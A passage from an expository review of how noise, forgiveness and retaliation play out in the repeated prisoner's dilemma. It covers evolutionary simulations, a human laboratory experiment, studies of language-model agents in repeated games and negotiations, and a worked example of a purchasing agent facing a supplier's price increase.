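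Simulated evolution also tends to favour contrition when strategies can take standing into account. Boerlijst and colleagues started 100 populations from constant defection, with a temptation of 5.5 and one execution error in a thousand moves. Contrite tit-for-tat or close variants took over in 79 of them. With a temptation of 3.5, these strategies took over in 71 populations, while win-stay, lose-shift or its variants took over in 20. Neither these populations nor the players in Wu and Axelrod's study faced perception errors, so both results support contrition only where players agree about what happened.

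In a student paper, *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, Gevers (2020) simulated players who moved around a grid, used energy to stay alive and died if they ran out. Highly generous strategies did well in harsh conditions, but contrite ones were the most successful when mistakes (again execution errors) or potential defectors were common.

Win-stay, lose-shift does have some support. In *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Martinez and colleagues (2017) derived a class of rules from the properties that a robust cooperative rule should have, and the class includes win-stay, lose-shift. Rules of this class evolved readily in their simulations. Some of them remember more than one round, as Prudent Pavlov in effect does, so the weakness Wu and Axelrod found in win-stay, lose-shift may come partly from ending retaliation too soon.

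### Longer memory

Yi and colleagues looked for a rule that could correct mistakes without tracking anyone's standing. It had to restore cooperation with another player using it, never be exploited repeatedly, and exploit unconditional cooperators to keep them from spreading. No deterministic rule based on only the previous round met all three requirements. Of the 65,536 based on the previous two rounds, four did, and only one of these also restored cooperation when both players erred at once.

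A player using this rule normally plays tit-for-tat. If she notices that her last move was a mistake, she does the opposite of the other player's last move until cooperation returns, or until he has defected twice in a row while she cooperated. The moves after Ann's accident in round 2 are as follows.

| Round | Ann | Bob | Points (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | defects by accident | cooperates | 5, 0 |
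| 3 | defects | defects | 1, 1 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 5 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |

Ann's second defection puts the two players on a path that Bob cannot start by himself, and so cannot exploit, although defecting again looks like the opposite of apologizing. Each player ends up 3 points short. When Yi and colleagues let the rule compete with all 16 deterministic rules that remember one round, it took over virtually the whole population from 99.3% of the starting mixtures. The rule handles perception errors less well. After one, the players may need another error to get back to cooperation, so misperceptions have to be much rarer than execution errors.

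How lenient can a player with a longer memory afford to be? Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, worked this out for players who respond to the other player's last n moves. They used a game in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. For a player who simply counts defections, the probability of cooperating after k defections in the last n rounds can be at most

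1 − (k/n)(c/b)

If a player is too likely to forgive a defection, the other player gains by defecting. When cooperating has a cost of 1 and gives the other player a benefit of 3, generous tit-for-tat can forgive a defection with a probability of at most 67%. The limit after a single defection rises to 83% for a player who remembers two rounds, and to 97% for one who remembers ten.

A longer memory spreads the punishment over more rounds without reducing the total. Each defection stays in memory for n rounds and lowers the chance of cooperation by c/(nb) in each of them, so the defector loses c/b acts of cooperation. Each act is worth b to him, so he loses c in total, exactly what he saved by defecting. Tit-for-two-tats breaks the limit because it always cooperates after a single defection in two rounds, and the alternating partner exploits this.

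In simulated evolution, Glynatsi and colleagues found that longer memory increased cooperation noticeably when players responded to the order of the other player's moves, but hardly at all when they only counted those moves. In the version published that December, they also varied the error rate, and longer memory still tended to promote cooperation. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) adds that the benefit grows with the length of the game, since short games provide too little history to use.

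The player with the longer memory doesn't always win. Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) found in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* that players with access to more complex strategies often lost out to players with simpler ones, although everyone did best when they all used complex strategies.

### What people do when they know about the noise

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) is the most thorough test with people. In it, 384 people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma for money at a Harvard laboratory. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, so games lasted eight rounds on average, and each person played about ten games with different partners. Cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. Thirty units were worth a dollar.

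In the main conditions, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Two further conditions, both with a ratio of 4, had error rates of 1/16 and zero. Players knew the error rate and learned when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had.

The table covers the last four games of each session. The fourth column shows how often players who had cooperated so far kept cooperating after their partner's first defection. The last column shows forgiveness, meaning how often players who had punished a defection returned to cooperating.

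| Benefit/cost | Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation after a first defection | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |

The 29% in the first row is uncertain because the paper's text gives 17% for the same measure. Either way, people were much less lenient when the ratio was 1.5, the only setting in which self-interested players cannot sustain cooperation.

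In the noisy games where players could let a first defection pass, they did so 63% to 77% of the time, compared with 13% to 42% in comparable games without noise in this experiment and two earlier ones. The fairest comparison is between games with a ratio of 4, where players let it pass 42% of the time without noise, 66% with noise of 1/8 and 77% with noise of 1/16. The increase from 42% to 66% fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Many players explained afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was an error. Players who let it pass in the games without noise must have had another reason, because every defection there was deliberate.

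Fudenberg and colleagues were surprised that people were somewhat more lenient at the lower error rate, since a defection is then stronger evidence of intent. A likely reason is that fewer players were hostile. The researchers estimated that 23% of players used uncooperative strategies at an error rate of 1/8, but only 11% at 1/16. If the rest always meant to cooperate, a partner's cooperation in one round and defection in the next cancel out as evidence, and the probability that he is friendly returns to the share of friendly players, which is 77% at the higher error rate and 89% at the lower one. Greater leniency at the lower rate was therefore reasonable.

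Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the mixture of 20 candidate strategies that best explained the moves players had intended. Eleven of the strategies appeared in meaningful numbers. In the table, a player using Grim defects permanently once either player has defected. The lenient versions of Grim require two or three consecutive rounds with a defection first.

| Inferred strategy | 1.5, noise 1/8 | 2, noise 1/8 | 2.5, noise 1/8 | 4, noise 1/8 | 4, noise 1/16 | 4, no noise |
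|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 29% | 17% | 14% | 23% | 5% | 7% |
| Tit-for-tat | 19% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Tit-for-two-tats or three | 6% | 3% | 22% | 29% | 66% | 0% |
| Two punishments after two defections | 0% | 11% | 11% | 12% | 8% | 0% |
| Grim | 14% | 7% | 11% | 4% | 3% | 15% |
| Lenient Grim | 12% | 46% | 26% | 16% | 9% | 16% |
| Others | 20% | 10% | 7% | 9% | 5% | 48% |

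With a ratio of 2, nearly half the players were slow to punish but never forgave once they started punishing, so leniency and forgiveness are separate habits. Fudenberg and colleagues found no evidence in the main conditions that anyone used win-stay, lose-shift, even with a ratio of 4, where theory allows it to sustain cooperation. This may be because people find it strange to cooperate just after both sides have defected. Contrite tit-for-tat was not among the 20 candidate strategies, so the estimates can't show how many players accepted punishment for their own accidents.

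Players seem to have been lenient for strategic reasons rather than out of kindness. At the end of the session, they could give money to a stranger, and those who gave more were no more lenient. No one took much advantage of lenient players, either. With a ratio of 4, defecting in the first round and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned only 0.2% more than the best strategy in use.

FORRT's replication atlas, a database of repeated studies, lists one replication of the experiment, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016. It classifies the replication as successful because the effect was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. This supports the basic finding, but not necessarily the exact shares of each strategy.

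Leniency does hurt a player whose opponent always defects. Such an opponent cooperates by accident once in eight rounds, and each time a lenient player starts cooperating with him again. Over an average game in this experiment, a tit-for-tat player would earn about 2.8 units less against him than by always defecting. The shortfall would be 5.0 units for tit-for-two-tats and 6.6 for tit-for-three-tats.

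Whether leniency is worthwhile depends on how many players are uncooperative and how much cooperation is worth. With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, where 43% of players were uncooperative, Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that always defecting would earn 3.7 units a game against the actual mix of players, tit-for-tat 2.4, tit-for-two-tats 1.5 and tit-for-three-tats 0.9. With a ratio of 4, almost a quarter of players still always defected, but tit-for-two-tats earned 29.7 units, the most of any strategy in use, while always defecting earned 21.0.

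## How language-model agents respond to an apparent betrayal in repeated games

When language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some never cooperate again after their opponent defects once, while others go straight back to cooperating. In most experiments on this, every defection by the opponent was deliberate, so the experiments could measure how harshly a model retaliates but not whether it mistakes accidents for attacks.

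### Early experiments

In *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100-round games against opponents that defected at random, some rarely and some often. None of the models tended to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people and seldom retaliated against opponents that defected in less than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated.

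An opponent that defects at random in 10% of rounds produces the same pattern of moves as one that always tries to cooperate but has 10% of its moves turned into defections by noise. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 played leniently against random opponents. This was not a good strategy, because a random opponent never responds to the other player's moves. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, always cooperating with an opponent that defects 20% of the time averages 2.4 points a round, while always defecting averages 4.2.

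In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got 0. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in all the rest, so it finished with 90 points and the program with 10. If GPT-4 had cooperated in every round, it would have got 72 and the program 82.

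The program's single defection seems to have set off GPT-4's switch to defecting. Defecting was also the most profitable response, since the program never retaliated, so GPT-4 might have been exploiting it. But against a program that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds, although it could have earned more by defecting.

When Akata and colleagues then told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again. This is how an observer should respond on learning that the error rate ε is above zero. GPT-4 may also have taken the remark as a hint that it ought to forgive. Either way, a single piece of information about the other player was enough to make it less harsh.

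### How much models differ

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which language models played each other and programs such as tit-for-tat and Grim. Before each move, a model saw the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after that round, and up to 20 earlier rounds. It then wrote a short justification for its move.

In one tournament with models from three companies, each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. The first three columns of figures show how often each model cooperated, depending on what happened in the previous round. After mutual cooperation, all three models cooperated about 99% of the time. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that two copies of a model are cooperating, noise turns one move into a defection, and both copies then follow these percentages.

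| Model | Cooperated after only the other defected | Cooperated after only it defected | Cooperated after both defected | Average rounds until both cooperate again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 65% | 40% | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 32% | 16% | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 16% | 15% | 49 |

Two copies of Claude 3 Haiku would recover from an apparent betrayal about as quickly as two generous tit-for-tat players that forgive each defection with probability 1/3, while two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash would usually still be retaliating against each other when the match ended.

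Payne and Alloui-Cros call the first of these percentages forgiveness, although much of it is leniency, because the model had not yet punished anyone. Leniency alone does not end a feud quickly. GPT-4o mini let nearly half of such defections pass, but after a round in which it alone had defected, it returned to cooperating only a third of the time. A contrite player would always cooperate after defecting by mistake.

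Claude 3 Haiku's percentages make it generous enough to exploit. An opponent that always defected would average about 3.06 points a round against those percentages, slightly more than the 3 points for mutual cooperation. Against GPT-4o mini's percentages, the same opponent would average 1.9 points.

These figures are less stable than they appear in the table. In another tournament with the same chance of ending, but with mostly simple programs as opponents, GPT-4o mini cooperated after only 16% of the defections that exploited it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash after 3%. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such shifts as a sign that the models, especially Gemini, adapt to their opponents. But a different mix of opponents can change a model's average even if it treats each opponent the same way. The researchers also ran each tournament only once.

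Newer models differ at least as much in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the last round of games with a known end, Anthropic's most advanced models still cooperated 57% of the time, while the newest Google models, which had cooperated until nobody could punish them, always defected. An agent judging a defection therefore needs to know which model it is playing. Those Google models normally defect in the last round, so doing so is weak evidence of their attitude to a particular partner.

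In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos (2026) also found marked differences in forgiveness and exploitation among seven models, based on more than 200,000 decisions. Telling models to be rational had opposite effects on different models. However, five to ten trial scenarios were enough to predict about half of the variation in a model's later choices (average R² of 0.51). A company could use such trials to estimate how readily an agent retaliates before letting it deal with anyone.

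In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) set language models against 240 known strategies. After an opponent defects, they count the model's next move as forgiveness if it cooperates and retaliation if it defects. The two shares must add up to 100%, so they measure a single trait, which includes leniency as well as forgiveness. Singh and colleagues describe the models as nice, provocable and generous, like the strategies that do well in tournaments.

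They also replaced one opponent with another in the middle of a game to see how quickly players adapted. They report in a table that the best model took 3.7 rounds and people took 5.4, but they write in the introduction that the models adapted more slowly than people. Only ten people took part, so the comparison would be weak even without this contradiction. Adapting quickly is also risky when there is noise, since a cluster of accidents can look like a change of strategy.

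### Mistaking retaliation for hostility

A model can misjudge an opponent even when every move takes effect as intended. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model of moderate size that writes out its reasoning before it chooses. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, one moved at random, and two played tit-for-tat and Grim. The prompt gave the usual payoffs, the last ten rounds and a 70% chance of another round, but did not name the game or the opponent's strategy.

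The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about which of the five strategies it was facing and one about its next move. They recorded the probability it gave each answer.

Against tit-for-tat, the model identified the strategy 49% of the time before reasoning and 51% after. But its probability of cooperating, which was the best response, fell from 71% to 35%. Against each of the other four opponents, reasoning made the best move more likely.

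The problem got worse as the games went on. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, the average probability that the model assigned to tit-for-tat after reasoning fell from 0.56 to 0.43, and the model's own probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects. Tit-for-tat defects only after the other player has defected, so the model had provoked every one of those defections.

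The model's mistake was partly due to the record, because after ten rounds of mutual defection, a tit-for-tat player and a constant defector look the same to someone who sees only those rounds. The model could have told them apart by cooperating once and watching the response.

- Continuing to defect is worth 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 points, against either opponent.
- Cooperating from now on with tit-for-tat is worth 0 in this round and 3 in each later one, or 7 points in total.
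- Cooperating once with a constant defector and then giving up loses 1 point.

The test is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the opponent plays tit-for-tat is above about 21%. The model's average estimate was twice that even late in the game, although in many rounds its estimate was close to 0% or 100%.

In other rounds, the model had enough evidence to identify its opponent but abandoned the right answer as it kept reasoning. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where it misidentified its opponent, it had reached the right answer earlier in the same reasoning. In one such round, it was almost certain that it faced tit-for-tat until it reviewed its own defection in round 3. A few sentences later it had dropped the idea, and it became more likely to defect.

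Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for ideas missing from the model's written reasoning, using a method that estimates which words its internal activity is leading towards. In one game against tit-for-tat, words about exploitation appeared in these estimates 605 tokens (short pieces of text) before the written reasoning mentioned exploitation. Across all the games, such words were most common against the random player and the one that always cooperated, which are the easiest to exploit, so they may equally reflect an opportunity to exploit the other player or a fear of being exploited.

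A longer record might have shown who started the feud, but it could also make a model less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout played a trust game without writing out its reasoning. It cooperated 54% of the time with one past round in the prompt, 22% with ten and 10% with 80. It also cooperated only 10% of the time with no history, so some memory helped. The study attributes such declines more to unstable behaviour than to systematic retaliation, at least when models don't write out their reasoning. Still, the benefits of longer memory that Glynatsi and colleagues found for simple strategies may not carry over to language models.

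### An imposed betrayal and a concession

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested whether cooperation between two Gemini Pro agents could recover from a betrayal. The agents played a Cournot game, in which each player chooses how much to sell and every extra unit lowers the price for both. A player who sells x units earns x × (15 − total sales). If both sell 5 units, each earns 25 and neither can gain by changing alone. If both sell 3.75, each earns 28.1.

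By round 5, both agents were selling 3.75. In round 6 the researchers set one agent's sales to 5.625, the most profitable way to cheat a partner who sells 3.75. The other agent retaliated by selling 5. Selling about 4.69 would have earned it the most, so it gave up about 0.1 points to reduce its opponent's score by 1.8. In round 7 the researchers cut the opponent's sales to 2.5, well below the cooperative level, and the retaliating agent went back to selling 3.75.

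Yao and colleagues call this cut an apology, but it was a sacrifice made without words, whereas models in *From Apology to Action* (2026) can apologise to each other in messages between rounds. The researchers imposed the betrayal, so the retaliating agent was in effect punishing its opponent for something the opponent had not chosen. Nothing in the published prompts suggested that moves could go wrong, so the agent had little reason to consider an accident.

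In the experiment, retaliation stopped as soon as the other side made a concession, but the paper describes only one run. The agents may also have been following instructions. A prompt in the paper's other game told agents to match a cooperative opponent and to punish one that exploited them, and the Cournot agents may have had a similar prompt.

### Games with real noise

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, did include accidents. The study uses four newer models to repeat a method that Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had used with ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model writes complete aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in advance, rather than choosing moves one at a time. It then turns the strategies into computer programs, which play matches of 1,000 rounds.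 In the noisy matches, each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 players. Each player had one of the three styles and drew one of 25 programs in that style for each match. Each population started with either four players of each style or eight aggressive players and two of each of the other styles. Successful players replaced unsuccessful ones until all 12 had the same style. The table gives the share of 500 simulations that ended with only aggressive players, using strategies that the models wrote in response to a direct prompt.

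| Model | Equal start, no noise | Equal start, 10% noise | Aggressive majority, no noise | Aggressive majority, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Noise made aggressive outcomes more common for all four models. When the simulations started with equal numbers of each style, noise had the same effect with two other kinds of prompt, one that disguised the game as an everyday situation and one that had the model criticise and rewrite its own strategies. If style made no difference, a third of these simulations would end with only aggressive players. Only three of the twelve combinations of model and prompt exceeded that share in the noisy simulations, so noise mostly removed the disadvantage of being aggressive and seldom made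 it an advantage.

This is probably because accidents interrupt cooperation, as they do with tit-for-tat. Without noise, the cooperative programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.98 points a round against each other, and its aggressive programs averaged 1.00. Accidents cost the cooperative programs much of that lead, while the aggressive programs have little cooperation to lose.

Strategies that do well without noise can do much worse with it. When GPT-5.4 Mini rewrote its own strategies, 70% of simulations without noise ended with only cooperative players, the highest share in the study. With noise, the share fell to 42%, the largest drop for any combination of model and prompt. Averaged over the three prompts, cooperative outcomes fell by 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the earlier study. The difference between the two models is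 not statistically significant, so it may not reflect progress. Each result also depends on a single set of strategies per model and prompt, and another set might have given different figures.

The noise here is real, but the setup tests foresight more than judgement. The model wrote its rules before the match and never saw the disputed move, so it could not judge whether the move was intentional. Many deployed agents make their decisions one at a time. The closest evidence for them is that GPT-4 changed its behaviour when it learned that the other player could err, though the defection in that experiment was not an accident.

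### Reciting strategies or inferring intentions

Language models' training data almost certainly includes descriptions of tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments. A model that forgives may therefore be repeating a known strategy without working out why its opponent defected. The difference matters outside the laboratory, where an agent may face a late payment or a curt message that no textbook strategy covers.

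Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their models were reasoning. They varied the chance that a match would end, and some opponents were other language models, whose play the literature did not describe. In a sample of the written justifications, about three-quarters of those by OpenAI's and Google's models referred to the opponent's behaviour. But this is weak evidence of reasoning. Two language models classified the justifications, and one counted any remark such as "they cooperated, so I will" as modelling the opponent, though a player who merely copied the last move could say the same.

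A model can also predict another player's moves correctly and not act on the prediction. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a game in which both players gain by choosing the same option but prefer different ones. Its opponent alternated between the two options. GPT-4 predicted this pattern correctly from round 5, or from round 3 when it only watched such a game, yet it kept choosing the option it preferred. When the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate too. The same instruction slightly increased mutual cooperation when GPT-4 played the prisoner's dilemma with people.

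*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that the language of the prompt affects how well models do in the prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that they respond to more than their opponents' moves. Models that did relatively well in English tended to do worse in Vietnamese, and vice versa.

The DeepSeek model seems to have recalled strategies it had read about, then used the record of play to choose among them. Its reasoning brought up tit-for-tat although the prompt never mentioned it, and its view of the opponent usually settled before its choice of move did. The best-known strategies are rules for responding to moves, and none of them describes a player who meant to cooperate and failed. A model that only compares its opponent with those rules may never consider an accident unless the prompt mentions one, which may explain why a short remark about mistakes had such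 an effect on GPT-4.

A researcher could test whether a model infers intentions or follows a memorized rule by showing it the same record of play with different stated error rates. A model that infers intentions should excuse fewer defections as the stated rate falls, while one that follows a memorized rule should respond the same way each time.

### Changing the game instead of the player

If models can't reliably tell an accident or a justified punishment from an attack, it may help to structure their interactions so that less depends on telling them apart. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of making cooperation worthwhile for self-interested agents, testing six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. When the models played each game once without any of these measures, all six always defected.

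- **Repetition:** the same two players meet again and remember what happened.
- **Reputation:** players change partners each round, but can see how a new partner behaved before.
- **Mediation:** a player can let a neutral program move for it. The program might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone.
- **Contracts:** players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

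In theory, all four mechanisms can support cooperation between players who care only about their own scores. In practice, contracts and mediation worked best, and cooperation from repeated play fell sharply when partners changed. Cooperation increased in simulations where successful models became more common. The models mostly cited self-interest to justify their choices, so they did not need to be kind to cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* treats this ranking as a starting point for testing more mechanisms.

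The mechanisms also differ in how much a player has to infer. With repetition, each player must decide what a defection meant. This is harder with reputation, because a defection on a stranger's record may have been exploitation, an accident or a fair response to someone who had cheated. To tell which, a player needs to know what the stranger's earlier partners did before the defection.

A contract can make it unnecessary to judge whether a defection was deliberate. Suppose two players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give him 2 points. Cooperating then earns 2 points whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1. If one player defects by accident, the other still gets the 2 points he would have got from mutual cooperation, so he has no reason to retaliate. The player who made the mistake gets 1 point instead of 2, whether or not anyone believes it was a mistake.

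The contract works for execution errors but not for perception errors. If a faulty log shows a defection that never happened, an innocent player has to pay and may well take the demand as an attack.

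## Language-model agents in negotiation

In a negotiation, the parties may disagree about whether anyone defected, whereas the rules of the prisoner's dilemma define which move is a defection and leave a player to judge only whether it was deliberate. An offer can fall anywhere between generous and insulting, and each side has to guess the other's costs and needs. Many moves that hurt the other side are also normal in negotiation, such as opening with a high price, answering slowly or hiding how badly one wants a deal. A buyer who treats these moves as attacks will walk away from sellers who were willing to deal.

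### Toughness without ill will

How hard an AI agent bargains often depends on who built it and how its owner set it up. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents based on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time but took 2.98 rounds on average, while theory predicts 1.25. Under the study's assumptions about the cost of waiting, the delay destroyed 21% to 34% of the possible gains.

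The most capable models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 compared with 2.75) and found better deals, which suggests that they were making proposals to learn what the other side would accept. A seller might nonetheless take the delay for stalling.

When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The patience that the prompt assigned to each agent affected the split more than the company did, accounting for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced. A purchasing agent that seems stubborn may therefore be following one line of its instructions. Liang and Xu measured agreements, delays and profits, but not what the agents believed about each other's intentions.

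### A supplier raises its price

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent agrees by phone with a supplier to buy 1,000 steel brackets at $10 each. Two days later, the supplier's written quotation lists them at $11.50. The discrepancy has at least three possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What would probably happen next |
|---|---|
| Cost shock | The supplier raises its prices to other customers too, and can show what its materials now cost |
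| Misunderstanding | The complaint surprises the supplier, and the extra $1.50 matches a specific item, such as delivery |
| Bad faith | The supplier's reasons keep changing, and it asks for more once the buyer has no alternative |

The agent may have caused a misunderstanding itself. If its software summarized the call and left out the words "plus delivery", the agent has a clear record of a promise that the supplier never made.

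Suppose the steel in each bracket cost $4 when they spoke. To help separate the three explanations, the agent could ask, "Will you sell at $10 plus any increase in the cost of the steel since our call?"

- If steel caused the whole increase, it must have risen by 37.5%, and the supplier loses nothing by accepting.
- If there was a misunderstanding, the supplier will say that steel isn't the issue and name what the $10 left out.
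- If steel has risen by only 5%, the formula gives $10.20. A supplier acting in bad faith would give up $1.30 a bracket by accepting, so it will probably refuse or look for another excuse.

The answers won't be perfectly reliable. The next table uses invented but plausible probabilities to show how much the buyer could learn from them. The last row follows from the others by Bayes' rule.

| Explanation | Probability before asking | Accepts the formula | Names a missing item | Refuses and names nothing |
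|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost shock | 50% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Misunderstanding | 30% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Bad faith | 20% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| **Probability of bad faith after this answer** | | 4% | 17% | 60% |

A flat refusal triples the probability that the supplier is acting in bad faith, but there is still a 40% chance that it is honest. An honest supplier may refuse because it prefers fixed prices.

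The buyer's best response also depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose another supplier would charge $12. If the buyer insists on $10 and an honest supplier withdraws, the buyer pays an extra 50 cents per bracket, or $500 in total. If the buyer pays $11.50 to a bluffing supplier who would have accepted $10, it overpays by $1,500. By the rule for retaliation given earlier, insisting is worthwhile only if the probability of bad faith is above 500/2,000, or 25%. That probability is 20% when the buyer first sees the quotation, so the buyer should not insist then, but it should after a flat refusal.

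### What agents believe about the other side

A few experiments have examined what negotiating agents believe their partners want, but not whether they believe their partners mean harm. The most detailed, *Mind or Message?* (2026), describes 160 negotiations between simulated agents whose true preferences the researchers knew. The researchers then froze the transcripts and ran 2,880 tests, changing one factor at a time to see how an agent's beliefs about its partner shifted.

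When the agents' own stake in the outcome changed, so did their beliefs about what a partner wanted, even though the partner had not changed. Rewriting the partner's messages in a different tone had much less effect. The agents almost always reached agreement, but they lost 20.5% of the value they could have shared. In 76.6% of deals, they missed an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing.

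An agent that wrongly assumes a conflict could easily mistake a harmless request for a hostile demand. If judgements of intent also depend on an agent's own stake, an agent with more to lose would see bad faith more often in the same evidence. The study didn't test this, but its method would suit the question well.

Knowing what the other side wants may not be enough to get a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents that were told their partner's preferences took them into account accurately and early in their reasoning, but this did not reliably improve their results. The opening offers largely determined the final agreement.

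Training may help. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that a small model negotiated better after training to infer its counterpart's private preferences and predict the counterpart's next action. The buyer of the brackets also needs to predict the supplier's next action, because the three explanations imply different ones.

### Warmth, dominance and deadlock

Most negotiation experiments measure only results. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) introduced NegotiationArena, an early test platform, and compared four models. GPT-4 negotiated best overall, and a model could win substantially more often by acting aggressively or pretending to be desperate. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) notes that newer models soon made these results outdated. The win rates don't measure whether the other model believed the pretense of desperation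 or gave in for another reason.

The largest experiment, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), was modeled on Axelrod's tournaments. In it, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held 180,098 negotiations with each other. In the final round, every agent met every other agent twice in each of three situations: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. A language model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own).

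Across all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal, warm agents earned more points than cold ones and left their counterparts more satisfied. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more than submissive ones. Warmth raised the average score because it prevented deadlock. For example, an agent that gets 50 points per deal and reaches a deal 90% of the time averages 45 points per negotiation, while one that gets 60 points per deal but reaches a deal only 70% of the time averages 42.

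The participants chose how warm to make their agents, so those who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects. It is also unclear why cold agents failed to reach deals. Their counterparts may have taken coldness for hostility, or may have disliked the offers. Vaccaro and colleagues measured deals, points and satisfaction, but not beliefs about intent. Each negotiation was independent of the others, so no agent could build trust over several negotiations or retaliate in a later one.

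Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says warmth may matter less when one side is much weaker, because a party with poor alternatives may keep negotiating however badly the other side treats it (quoted in Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*).

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reported that few studies had systematically examined agents that bargain for consumers against the agents of businesses. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a later experiment in which Anthropic had agents trade real goods for its own employees rather than for customers. Claude interviewed 69 of them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and gave each an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then negotiated for a week without consulting anyone. In the version of the market that counted, they agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

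Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent, when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Yet people rated the deals about equally fair, with 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

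Nobody had cheated the people with weaker agents, so they would have been wrong to take a bad price as a sign of bad faith. But their ratings suggest that people can't be relied on to notice when their agent is doing badly.

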